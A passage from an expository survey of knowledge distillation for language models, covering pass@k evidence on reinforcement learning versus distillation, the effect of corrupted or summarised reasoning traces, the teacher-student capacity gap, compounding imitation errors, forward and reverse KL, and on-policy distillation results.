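and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Imagine a test with two problems. A base model solves each of them 5% of the time, while a trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. The trained model is far ahead on a single attempt, with an average of 45% against 5%. With 100 attempts, the base model reaches 99.4% and the trained model is stuck at 50%. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large $k$ measures how many problems are within its reach at all.

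*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in real models. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. The paper concludes that this kind of training made models find solutions more reliably but didn't enable them to solve new problems, and left them unable to solve some that the base models could.

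Yue and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen student with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with a version of that base model trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike the reinforcement-learning version, the distilled student solved clearly more problems than the base model at every value of $k$. They take this to mean that the student had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

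Lucky guesses could distort such curves. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. To rule this out, the researchers read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On AIME, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They saw the same pattern between base and reinforcement-trained models in programming, where guessing is nearly useless because the code has to pass a set of tests.

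The evidence on distillation is thinner than the evidence on reinforcement learning because it comes from one 7B student. That student trained on 800,000 samples, from which it could have learned mathematical facts and techniques as well as habits of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two. It found that distillation reliably raised accuracy, but extended the range of problems a student could solve only when the training data introduced new knowledge. When the data conveyed only reasoning patterns, students got better at the easier questions and worse at the hardest ones, much as they did after reinforcement learning. On this account, Yue's student went beyond its base model because the traces contained mathematics it didn't know, not because they showed it how to check and backtrack.

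Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning is this limited. Kim and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, their small models produced good answers that they had not produced before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the method can take a model beyond its base if the training problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training and better exploration might change their result. Their finding is best read as describing reinforcement learning as developers of open models practised it in early 2025.

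Calling an ability "latent" can also hide how hard it is to use. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has the ability by this measure, but nobody can use it without a way to identify the correct attempt. Training that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 90% adds almost nothing at $k$ = 10,000, but it makes the model far more useful to someone who asks once. The measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues also point to this distinction between having an ability and using it reliably.

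Some of the ability that looks latent may also have come from other teachers. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages in its base model's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check how much this exposure mattered, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2-Math-7B. At least some ability to reason was therefore present without leaked reasoning traces, although the score is far below the 55.5% of DeepSeek's 7B student, which started from a newer Qwen model.

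### The structure of a trace and its content

If traces mostly bring out an existing ability, errors in them shouldn't matter much. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces in different ways before training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. With intact traces, the student reached 56.7% on AIME 2024. Randomly changing half of the numbers in the traces lowered the score by only 3.3 points. Using traces that ended in wrong answers, or removing typical reasoning words such as "wait", also did little harm. But shuffling two thirds of the steps, without changing their content, lowered the score by 13.3 points.

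This might happen because the student can already compute that 47 × 6 is 282, and one trace that gives 291 won't change that. Random errors also push the student in different directions, so their effects largely cancel out. But the steps follow a similar order in every trace: set up the problem, try an approach, check the result, and go back if it fails. Shuffling the steps removes this shared pattern.

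This evidence comes from a 30-problem test, where 3.3 points is one problem and 13.3 points is four. The baseline is also uncertain, since Li's team measured the untrained model at 16.7% and Muennighoff's team measured the same model at 26.7%. However, Guha and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They tried many ways of filtering wrong answers out of their dataset, and none clearly improved the student models.

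These results don't show that a weak teacher would do just as well. The structure that survived the damage came from strong reasoning models, which had learned through reinforcement when to check their work and when to give up on an approach. The student was also a 32B model pretrained on a good deal of mathematics. A student without the relevant knowledge couldn't correct the wrong numbers and would probably learn them.

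Li and colleagues' results suggest that content hardly matters, while Yue and colleagues' suggest that distilled students acquire something new, but the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, which a student can improve by using what it already knows more effectively. Yue and colleagues measured the range of problems a student can solve given enough attempts, and Kim's experiments suggest that new content is what extends it. Most likely, a student learns the structure of good reasoning quickly, even from imperfect examples, but needs many more examples to learn new mathematics, and these probably have to be correct. Nobody has confirmed this by corrupting the reasoning traces and then measuring pass@k at large $k$.

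### Exact traces and summaries

Many developers now show only a summary of their models' reasoning, so it matters how much of a trace's value a summary keeps. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), which sets out the company's measures against unauthorised distillation, describes a test of this with student models that learned coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. OpenAI compared the students after supervised imitation and a small amount of reinforcement learning, which didn't close the gap, though longer reinforcement learning might have.

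OpenAI has a commercial interest in the finding, because it supports the company's decision to hide its traces. But Griot and colleagues, who have no such interest, found the same thing using open-weight teachers. They had a second model shorten each trace to its essential steps and insights, which reduced the text to 9–21% of its original length on average. Training on full traces gave better results in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Students trained on the better of the two shortened versions scored 2 to 8 percentage points lower than those trained on full traces.

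A shortened trace keeps much of the value of a full one. In two of the three LoRA cases above, students trained on shortened traces were closer to those trained on full traces than to those trained on answers alone. In the third, they fell about halfway between. The method of shortening also matters. Smaller students usually did worse with traces that were simply cut off than with traces rewritten to the same length. A cut-off trace stops partway and then jumps to the result, while a rewritten one still runs from the problem to the answer.

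High-level summaries like those OpenAI tested may lose more than Griot's shortened traces did, because those traces kept the logical steps. Those experiments also used mostly short questions with a single right answer. Coding and security work involves longer chains of decisions, so a summary can omit more.

### A teacher that reasons, without its traces

A student might benefit from a reasoning teacher even if it sees only the teacher's final answers, because those answers may be better. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, July 2026) tested this with a very small student, Qwen3-0.6B. The task was to read a news article, write a short summary and assign five labels, such as the article's tone and urgency. One teacher was DeepSeek's 8B Llama model, which had itself been a student. The other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is the same size but doesn't write reasoning traces. Each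 teacher provided final outputs for about 400 articles. Three AI judges checked the summaries of 93 new articles against a list of requirements and decided by majority vote.

| Model | Summary requirements met (%) | Labels correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.3 | 47.9 |
| Student of the reasoning teacher | 75.1 | 55.3 |
| Student of the non-reasoning teacher | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Reasoning teacher | 88.6 | 67.7 |
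| Non-reasoning teacher | 68.8 | 67.8 |

The student of the reasoning teacher recovered 58% of the gap on summaries, while the other student barely improved. On labels, the reasoning teacher gave its student no advantage. The two teachers were equally good at labelling, so neither had more to teach. A label is also just one word from a short list, so a student can learn little more from a better teacher's labels than from a worse one's.

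Chaganti attributes the better summaries to the teacher's ability to reason, but the two teachers also differed in other ways. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the reasoning teacher on 800,000 samples from a much larger model, including general writing, which could have improved its prose whether or not it reasoned. Most of the gap between the students on questions of substance came from one requirement, that the summary contain a specific takeaway. The reasoning teacher's student met it 68.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the other student.

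A specific summary can still be inaccurate. On the 22 shortest articles, the judges found 55% of the summaries from the student trained by the reasoning teacher faithful to the source, compared with 64% for the untrained model and 74% for the other student. In one summary, the reasoning teacher's student described a president's term as an "Obama-style conflict", a phrase with no basis in the article. The sample is small, and Chaganti treats the result as a tendency, but it resembles the unfounded confidence of models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

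## Can a teacher be too strong for its student?

In an early experiment, Ba and Caruana's shallow speech network made fewer errors after learning to imitate an ensemble of deeper networks than after learning from the original labels. This result suggests that a student should learn from the best teacher available.

Cho and Hariharan (2019) and Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) found that a better teacher could produce a worse student, an effect now known as the capacity gap. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Cho and Hariharan addressed it by stopping the teacher's training early, while Mirzadeh and colleagues added a model of intermediate size that learned from the teacher and then taught the student. Both remedies give the student a weaker teacher than the best one available.

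Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that students often fail to match their teacher's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so. Imitation often improved the students' accuracy anyway, so a student can benefit from a teacher without closely copying it. A student's limits therefore depend on whether training finds the right weights, as well as on what its network can represent.

### A formula for the student's loss

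Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, measured the capacity gap in language models. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities at each position in existing text, not from text that the teacher wrote. The researchers fitted this formula to 697 distillation runs:

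$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\,\bigl(1 + r^{1/f_1}\bigr)^{-c_1 f_1}\,\bigl(A N_S^{-\alpha} + B D_S^{-\beta}\bigr)^{\gamma}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's average loss per token on ordinary text, where lower is better. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and $r$ compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde{L}_S$. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are fitted constants, of which $d_1$, $f_1$ and $c_1$ control where the curve bends, how sharply and how much.

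A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a loss of $L_T$. Everything after that first term is the loss added by imperfect copying. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, so a better teacher is harder to copy.

For example, a student might have 198 million parameters and train on 3.96 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With the published constants, its loss would be 2.789 under ordinary training, and the last bracket, raised to the power $\gamma$, is 3.36. If the teacher's loss is 2.0, the student's loss is 2.0 + 0.171 × 0.946 × 3.36, or about 2.54. The table repeats the calculation for other teachers.

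| Teacher's loss | Cost of imperfect copying | Student's loss | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.237 | 2.637 | 39% |
| 2.0 | 0.543 | 2.543 | 31% |
| 1.9 | 0.634 | 2.534 | 29% |
| 1.7 | 0.861 | 2.561 | 21% |

As the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 1.9, the student's falls by 0.10. When the teacher's loss falls further to 1.7, the loss added by imperfect copying rises by more than the teacher's falls, so the student gets slightly worse. It still does much better than it would with ordinary training. The student also gains less and less of the teacher's advantage, which is a bigger effect in this example than the slight decline.

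The evidence for the capacity gap comes from the measured curves, in which some students got worse as their teachers improved. The example isn't evidence by itself, because its final rise is about 1%, roughly the size of the formula's prediction error. Its last row is also an extrapolation, since a loss of 1.7 is lower than the 1.89 or so that the researchers' own law for ordinary training predicts for their largest model on their largest dataset.

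Busbridge and colleagues also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A large teacher trained on little data and a small one trained on a lot produce equally good students if their losses are the same. So the capacity gap is a difference in how well the teacher and student learn, and size is only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed that the best teacher size grows in proportion to student size. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case that holds when each teacher has the most efficient balance of size and training data.

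### When distillation beats ordinary training

Whether distillation is worth the compute depends mainly on whether the teacher already exists. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, the formula always predicts a better student from using all the compute to train the student directly. If the teacher already exists, or will also serve users or teach other students, distillation gives a better student up to some amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up with distillation and usually overtakes it.

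Ordinary training eventually beats distillation because more data brings the student closer to the best a model of its size can do. With unlimited data, distillation reaches the same point only if the teacher is exactly right for that student. A weaker teacher's errors hold the student back, and a stronger teacher is too hard to copy. In computer vision, Beyer and colleagues (2022) found that distillation works best when training is very long. Their students saw the same images many times, while Busbridge's students saw mostly new text, which may explain the difference.

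Even a teacher that is already trained adds computation, because it has to process every token that the student trains on. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token, so a teacher three times the student's size roughly doubles the computation per training token.

A teacher can also be too weak to be worth using, and in these experiments the larger students often had this problem. In one set of runs with 20 tokens per parameter, a student with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher than with ordinary training, while a student with 1.82 billion did better only with the teachers trained with the most compute.

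These results are about pretraining on a teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students that train on a teacher's text, but they didn't test this. Most of their models scored close to chance on grade-school maths, so we can learn little about reasoning from the formula.

### Small students and long reasoning traces

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in supervised imitation. They fine-tuned ten students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to up to 7,500 competition maths problems. In one comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long traces with checking and backtracking, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions. In another, both teachers wrote ordinary solutions, but one had 72 billion parameters and the other 3 billion. The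 researchers kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five maths tests.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
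| Qwen2.5, 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. The result for teacher size is weaker because only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and one of those differences was under a point. Two of the five tests are also very short. One more correct answer on the 30-problem AIME test raises a student's average by 0.7 points, which is more than the difference between long and short traces for the 3B Llama student.

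The largest difference in the table, 13.7 points for the 32B Qwen student, partly reflects the choice of teachers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short solutions, so this student was training on its own answers and had little to learn from them.

Training on a mix of long and short traces helped. The 3B Qwen student scored 45.9% with one part long traces to four parts short ones, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone. The 3B Llama student rose from 33.1% to 35.1%. With long traces alone, the Qwen student wrote about 3,400 tokens per answer and sometimes repeated itself without stopping. With the mix, it wrote about 1,250 and still considered alternative approaches.

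Mixing the two teachers' solutions in the same proportions also helped, taking the 3B Qwen student to 45.8%, compared with 39.7% and 39.4% for each set alone. Neither set was clearly easier for this student to learn from, so some of the benefit may come from variety rather than a better level of difficulty. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers compared different proportions on the same five tests.

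Other studies suggest that small students can learn from long traces if they get enough of them. In Griot's experiments, even a student with 0.8 billion parameters did better with full traces than with shortened ones, but it trained on about 283,000 of them. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 samples. Li's 3B Qwen student, twice the size, scored 3.3% on the same test after training on long traces. The students and teachers also differed, so the amount of data may not explain the whole contrast. Even so, Li's result doesn't establish a fixed minimum size for learning to reason at length.

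The capacity gap has at least three possible causes, each with a different remedy. The student may have too few parameters to represent what the teacher computes, in which case it needs a weaker teacher or a bigger network. The teacher's text may be unlike anything the student would write, in which case rewriting the text should help. Or the text may contain steps the student can't carry out, which would need to be broken into smaller ones.

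### Too few parameters

Busbridge and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how a better teacher can harm a student that is too small. The target is a sum of components, of which the teacher can use the first $m$ and the student only the first $n$. Each has a limit on the overall size of its coefficients.

Suppose the target has four components, each with a coefficient of 1, and the student can use only two of them. For both teacher and student, the norm of the coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares) can be at most 1.5. A teacher that can use the same two components gives each a coefficient of 1, and the student copies them exactly. Both models miss the other two components, so each has an error of about 1.41. A teacher that can use all four components would need a norm of 2 to match the target, so it has to shrink each coefficient to 0.75. This teacher's error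 is only 0.5, but the student copies the 0.75 for its two components and still misses the other two, which raises the student's error to about 1.46.

The harm arises because the teacher uses part of a limited budget on things the student can't learn, which leaves less for things it can. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks solving a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. A student improved and then got worse as they made its teacher larger, or as they gave a teacher of fixed size more training data. The pattern appeared only if the task had both an easy part and a hard part.

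Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, also analyse a simple model, linear regression, but reach a much more optimistic result. A teacher learns from $N$ examples with noisy labels, and the student then learns from an unlimited supply of the teacher's answers. Both models rely on many features, some strong and some weak. The strength of the $k$-th feature falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, and a higher $\alpha$ means a weaker model. The researchers compare the student's error with what it would have been after training on the original $N$ examples, counting only error above the best that the student's features allow. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the advantage of having a teacher grows at least as fast as $N^{\kappa}$, where

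$$\kappa = (\alpha_T - 1 - \beta)\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_T} - \frac{1}{\alpha_S}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_T$ is the teacher's parameter, $\alpha_S$ is the student's, and $\beta$ describes how much of the task depends on weak features. For a given teacher, a weaker student benefits more from extra data. With $\alpha_T = 2$, $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha_S = 3$, $\kappa$ is 1/6, so 64 times as much data doubles the advantage. If the student is weaker, with $\alpha_S = 4$, then $\kappa$ is 1/4 and the same increase multiplies the advantage by 2.8.

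A model that learns from noisy examples picks up strong features first and may never learn the weak ones. A stronger model learns more of the weak features from the same examples. Its answers add no random noise, and it can supply as many as the student needs, so the student eventually learns features it couldn't have picked out from the original data. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when image models learned to estimate people's ages from photographs. Students did better with a large teacher's predictions than with the true ages, and weaker students improved more.

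The two analyses disagree because they make different assumptions. In Busbridge's model, as the teacher gets better overall, it gets worse at the things the student can learn. In Wu's, the teacher improves without getting worse at anything, and the student has unlimited data to copy it with. Real language models probably fall between the two. A stronger model is rarely worse at simple things, which favours Wu's version, but most students get a limited number of examples rather than the unlimited data Wu assumes.

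Parameter count alone can't explain Li's results either. A 1.5B Qwen model with extra training in maths lost much less from long traces than the general 1.5B model, so what a student already knows also matters.

### Unfamiliar text

Li, Yue and colleagues suspected that small students struggle with text too different from their own. They checked which tokens changed most in the students' rankings after training on long traces or on the large teacher's solutions. Most were stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This shows that the students were adapting to a new way of writing, but not that the adaptation lowered their scores.

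The researchers also found a larger gap in base models than in assistant versions of the same size. The assistant versions had probably already seen many worked solutions, so a teacher's solution would be less of a change for them. This fits the idea that familiarity matters, though another possible explanation is that the assistant versions were better at maths.

Wang (2026) reports in *TraceForge* that a student model scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two coding tests when it learned from reasoning in the style of its own model family rather than the teacher's own reasoning, with the teacher's answers held fixed. However, Wang ran each condition only once and promotes a related service.

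Familiar text isn't enough by itself. In Li's comparison of teacher sizes, the small teacher was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the 3B Qwen student was learning from its own correct solutions. These were as familiar as text can be but contained little that was new to it, and the student scored 39.4%, compared with 39.7% when it learned from the 72B teacher. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capacity gap also appears when the student trains on text it wrote itself and the teacher only scores that text. Unfamiliar wording can't be the cause there, although the teacher's probabilities may still be very different from the student's.

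### Steps the student can't carry out

A teacher might write that a sum "clearly" equals some formula and move on. A student can learn to produce the same sentence, but on a new problem it has to find the right formula itself. If it can't, copying the rest of the solution won't help much.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of failure occurs. They gave each student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and had it write the rest, four times for each length. They call the share of attempts that end in the right answer "prefix recovery". They tested three Qwen3 models on the same 1,000 solutions. The smallest model tended to do badly on half of these problems (the "fragile" ones) and well on the other half (the "robust" ones).

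| Student | All solutions | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

Even when given half of a correct solution on average, the smallest model finished fewer than half of the fragile solutions. It did much better on these when given more of the text, and the gap between its results on robust and fragile solutions shrank from 66 points with 25% of the text to 23 points with 75%. So it could often do the final steps, and the obstacle was somewhere in the middle. The test involves no training, which suggests that a weak model may also be unable to follow a strong model's notes in its prompt.

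The difference between the fragile and robust halves overstates the effect of size. The researchers chose the fragile solutions because the smallest model did badly on them. Another model of the same size would probably do better on them, because it would fail on somewhat different problems. The rise from 71.0% to 91.9% across all the solutions is more reliable.

The researchers also tested whether the student or the teacher determines which solutions are difficult. Using the same 8B teacher for all three students, they compared the update from training on a solution's text with the update from training on the teacher's probabilities, and measured how much the two differed in direction. For the 0.6B student, the updates disagreed more on fragile solutions than on robust ones, by 0.99 standard deviations. This gap fell to 0.71 for the 1.7B student and 0.23 for the 4B student. When the researchers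 replaced the 8B teacher with a 4B one, the two smaller students had trouble with largely the same solutions as before.

This suggests that difficulty depends more on the student than on the strength of the teacher. But the researchers changed only the model that supplied the probabilities, not the solutions, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger teacher writes solutions that are harder to follow.

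The study also included training, in which each student learned from the probabilities of the next larger Qwen3 model, so only the 4B student had the 8B model as its teacher. The 0.6B student gained 4.3 points on olympiad maths and 3.7 on programming, and the 1.7B student gained 2.6 and 2.4. The 4B student didn't improve in maths and gained 1.8 points in programming, while the 8B student lost a point in maths and gained less than one in programming. Larger students may have had less to gain, but size wasn't the only difference between the runs. The two larger students trained with LoRA while the smaller ones updated all their weights, and the teacher and student were closer together at each step up in size.

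In a separate experiment, the researchers compared training on the teacher's probabilities with training on text alone. On a maths test, students trained on the probabilities scored 15.8 points higher when the training solutions were fragile and 8.8 points higher when they were not. A solution's text shows the student only one way to continue at each point, which the student may be unable to follow. The probabilities also include the teacher's alternatives, some of which the student may be able to follow.

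## Does it help to correct the student's own attempts?

Supervised imitation never shows the student what to do after its own mistakes, because in training it always continues the teacher's text. Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what its teacher would write. The chance that it has not departed after 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Once it departs, it is continuing text unlike anything it was trained on, so further mistakes become more likely. Traces that contain false starts, like DeepSeek-R1's, help a little, but they show the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's.

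### How errors compound

Robotics researchers met this problem earlier, when they trained programs to drive or play games by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If the learner chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in situations that the expert gets into, then over $T$ steps

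$$J_{\text{learner}} \leq J_{\text{expert}} + T^2 \epsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1. The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it.

A copying task shows how this happens. At each step, a model has to repeat the last symbol it wrote, and it slips 1% of the time, writing the other of two possible symbols. One slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip cancels it. The model writes about 0.5 wrong symbols on average over 10 steps and about 29 over 100, so a task ten times as long produces more than 50 times as many errors.

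Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action it would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. After several rounds, the training data covers the learner's own mistakes. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, the bound becomes

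$$J_{\text{learner}} \leq J_{\text{expert}} + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

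Both bounds describe worst cases, and it's less clear how much they matter for language models. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether the gap between the two approaches is this large. One reason for doubt is that supervised imitation minimises a loss summed over whole texts. If a student's total loss were almost as low as the teacher's own, it would produce texts of any length with nearly the teacher's probabilities. But a weak student may never get its loss that low.

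There is some direct evidence that errors build up in small students. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured the extra error that GPT-2 students with about 125 million parameters accumulated from continuing their own text. This error kept growing with answer length under standard distillation, but in a student trained on its own attempts it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

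### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To correct an attempt, developers usually compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's by KL divergence, which has two directions. With $p$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$ and $q$ for the student's,

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives low probability to something the teacher might write. The reverse version uses the student's probability instead, so it is large when the student is likely to write something the teacher wouldn't.

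Suppose that at some point in an answer two tokens are good and one is bad. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and there are two possible students.

| | Good token A | Good token B | Bad token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Student 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

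Student 1 is much better on forward KL, because student 2 gives token B almost no probability. Student 2 is only slightly better on reverse KL, even though it writes the bad token just 2% of the time and student 1 writes it a third of the time. Student 2 is clearly the better model for someone who wants one correct answer, but it is worse for someone who wants varied answers, since it nearly always writes the same thing.

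The direction of the KL divergence would hardly matter if the student could match its teacher exactly, because both forward and reverse KL would be zero. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that an exact match requires enough capacity and perfect optimisation, which real students rarely have.

### On-policy distillation

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing the next action, and training is "on-policy" when the model learns from its own current behaviour. On-policy distillation applies this to a student and teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company in October 2025, describes a simple version:

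1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and gives its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. Each token gets a score, $\log p - \log q$. If the student gave a token 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the score is −3.0. If the student gave 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.8, it is +0.47.
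4. An update to the student's weights makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

The score, averaged over the student's own text, is the negative reverse KL, so raising the score reduces the reverse KL. This method scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole attempt. Thinking Machines Lab compares the method to a chess teacher grading each of your moves, and supervised imitation to watching a grandmaster play from positions you'd never reach.

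In one example, a 4B-parameter student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. Scoring each token can therefore locate the source of an error, which a single grade for the whole answer can't do.

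### The first experiments

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied a general form of the DAgger idea to language models, with adjustable settings for the share of text that the student writes and for the divergence. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students 77 million to 800 million, and all had already been fine-tuned on the task. On average, training on the student's own text improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in grade-school maths. In summarisation, a student trained this way on 5% of the articles, without any human summaries, beat one trained by standard distillation on all the articles and summaries.

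The best divergence varied by task. Forward KL did well in maths, reverse KL was much better for following instructions, and mixtures of the two were best in translation. Training on the student's own text helped in every case, which suggests that the source of the training text matters more than the direction of the KL.

Gu and colleagues developed MiniLLM at about the same time, and used reverse KL throughout. In one experiment, a LLaMA 7B student learned to follow instructions from a 13B teacher, and GPT-4 graded the answers against human-written ones. The student scored 73.0 after training on human-written answers, 73.6 after supervised imitation of the teacher, and 76.4 with MiniLLM. The teacher scored 79.0. Supervised imitation therefore recovered 10% of the gap between the 73.0 baseline and the teacher, and MiniLLM recovered 57%. GPT-4 is a fallible judge, but overlap with the reference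 answers gives the same order, with 35% of the gap recovered by supervised imitation and 79% by MiniLLM.

Gu and colleagues' training was less stable, though, partly because they scored each token by everything that followed it as well as by itself. Students soon began producing short, repetitive or meaningless strings that the teacher gave high probability. Gu and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and let the teacher's probabilities influence which tokens the student wrote. Without the length adjustment, one small student's word-overlap score fell from 24.6 to 14.7.

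### Scores and compute

Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8B Qwen3 base model by supervised imitation of a reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from their earlier results, the researchers estimated that supervised imitation would have needed about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used about a ninth as much computation as supervised imitation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate them.

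Those ratios depend on an extrapolation that may be too favourable to supervised imitation, since its gains could have stalled before 70%. They also assume a 32B teacher, but the researchers used an 8B model, which had done slightly better.

The comparison with reinforcement learning comes from the Qwen team, whose results inspired the experiment. The team tried both methods, starting from an 8B model that had already learned by imitation.

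| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised imitation | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results in a tenth of the time. As with DeepSeek's students, though, that figure doesn't include the time spent making the teacher.

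Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8B base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. According to the lab, most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, and a student can skip that search once a teacher has found one.

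Training the student on a single maths prompt, with 256 attempts in each of 20 steps, was even enough to bring it close to the teacher's score. One prompt can't contain much mathematics, so the student must have learned a general way of working and applied it to knowledge it already had. This was an easy case, because the teacher and student differed only by a short period of training.

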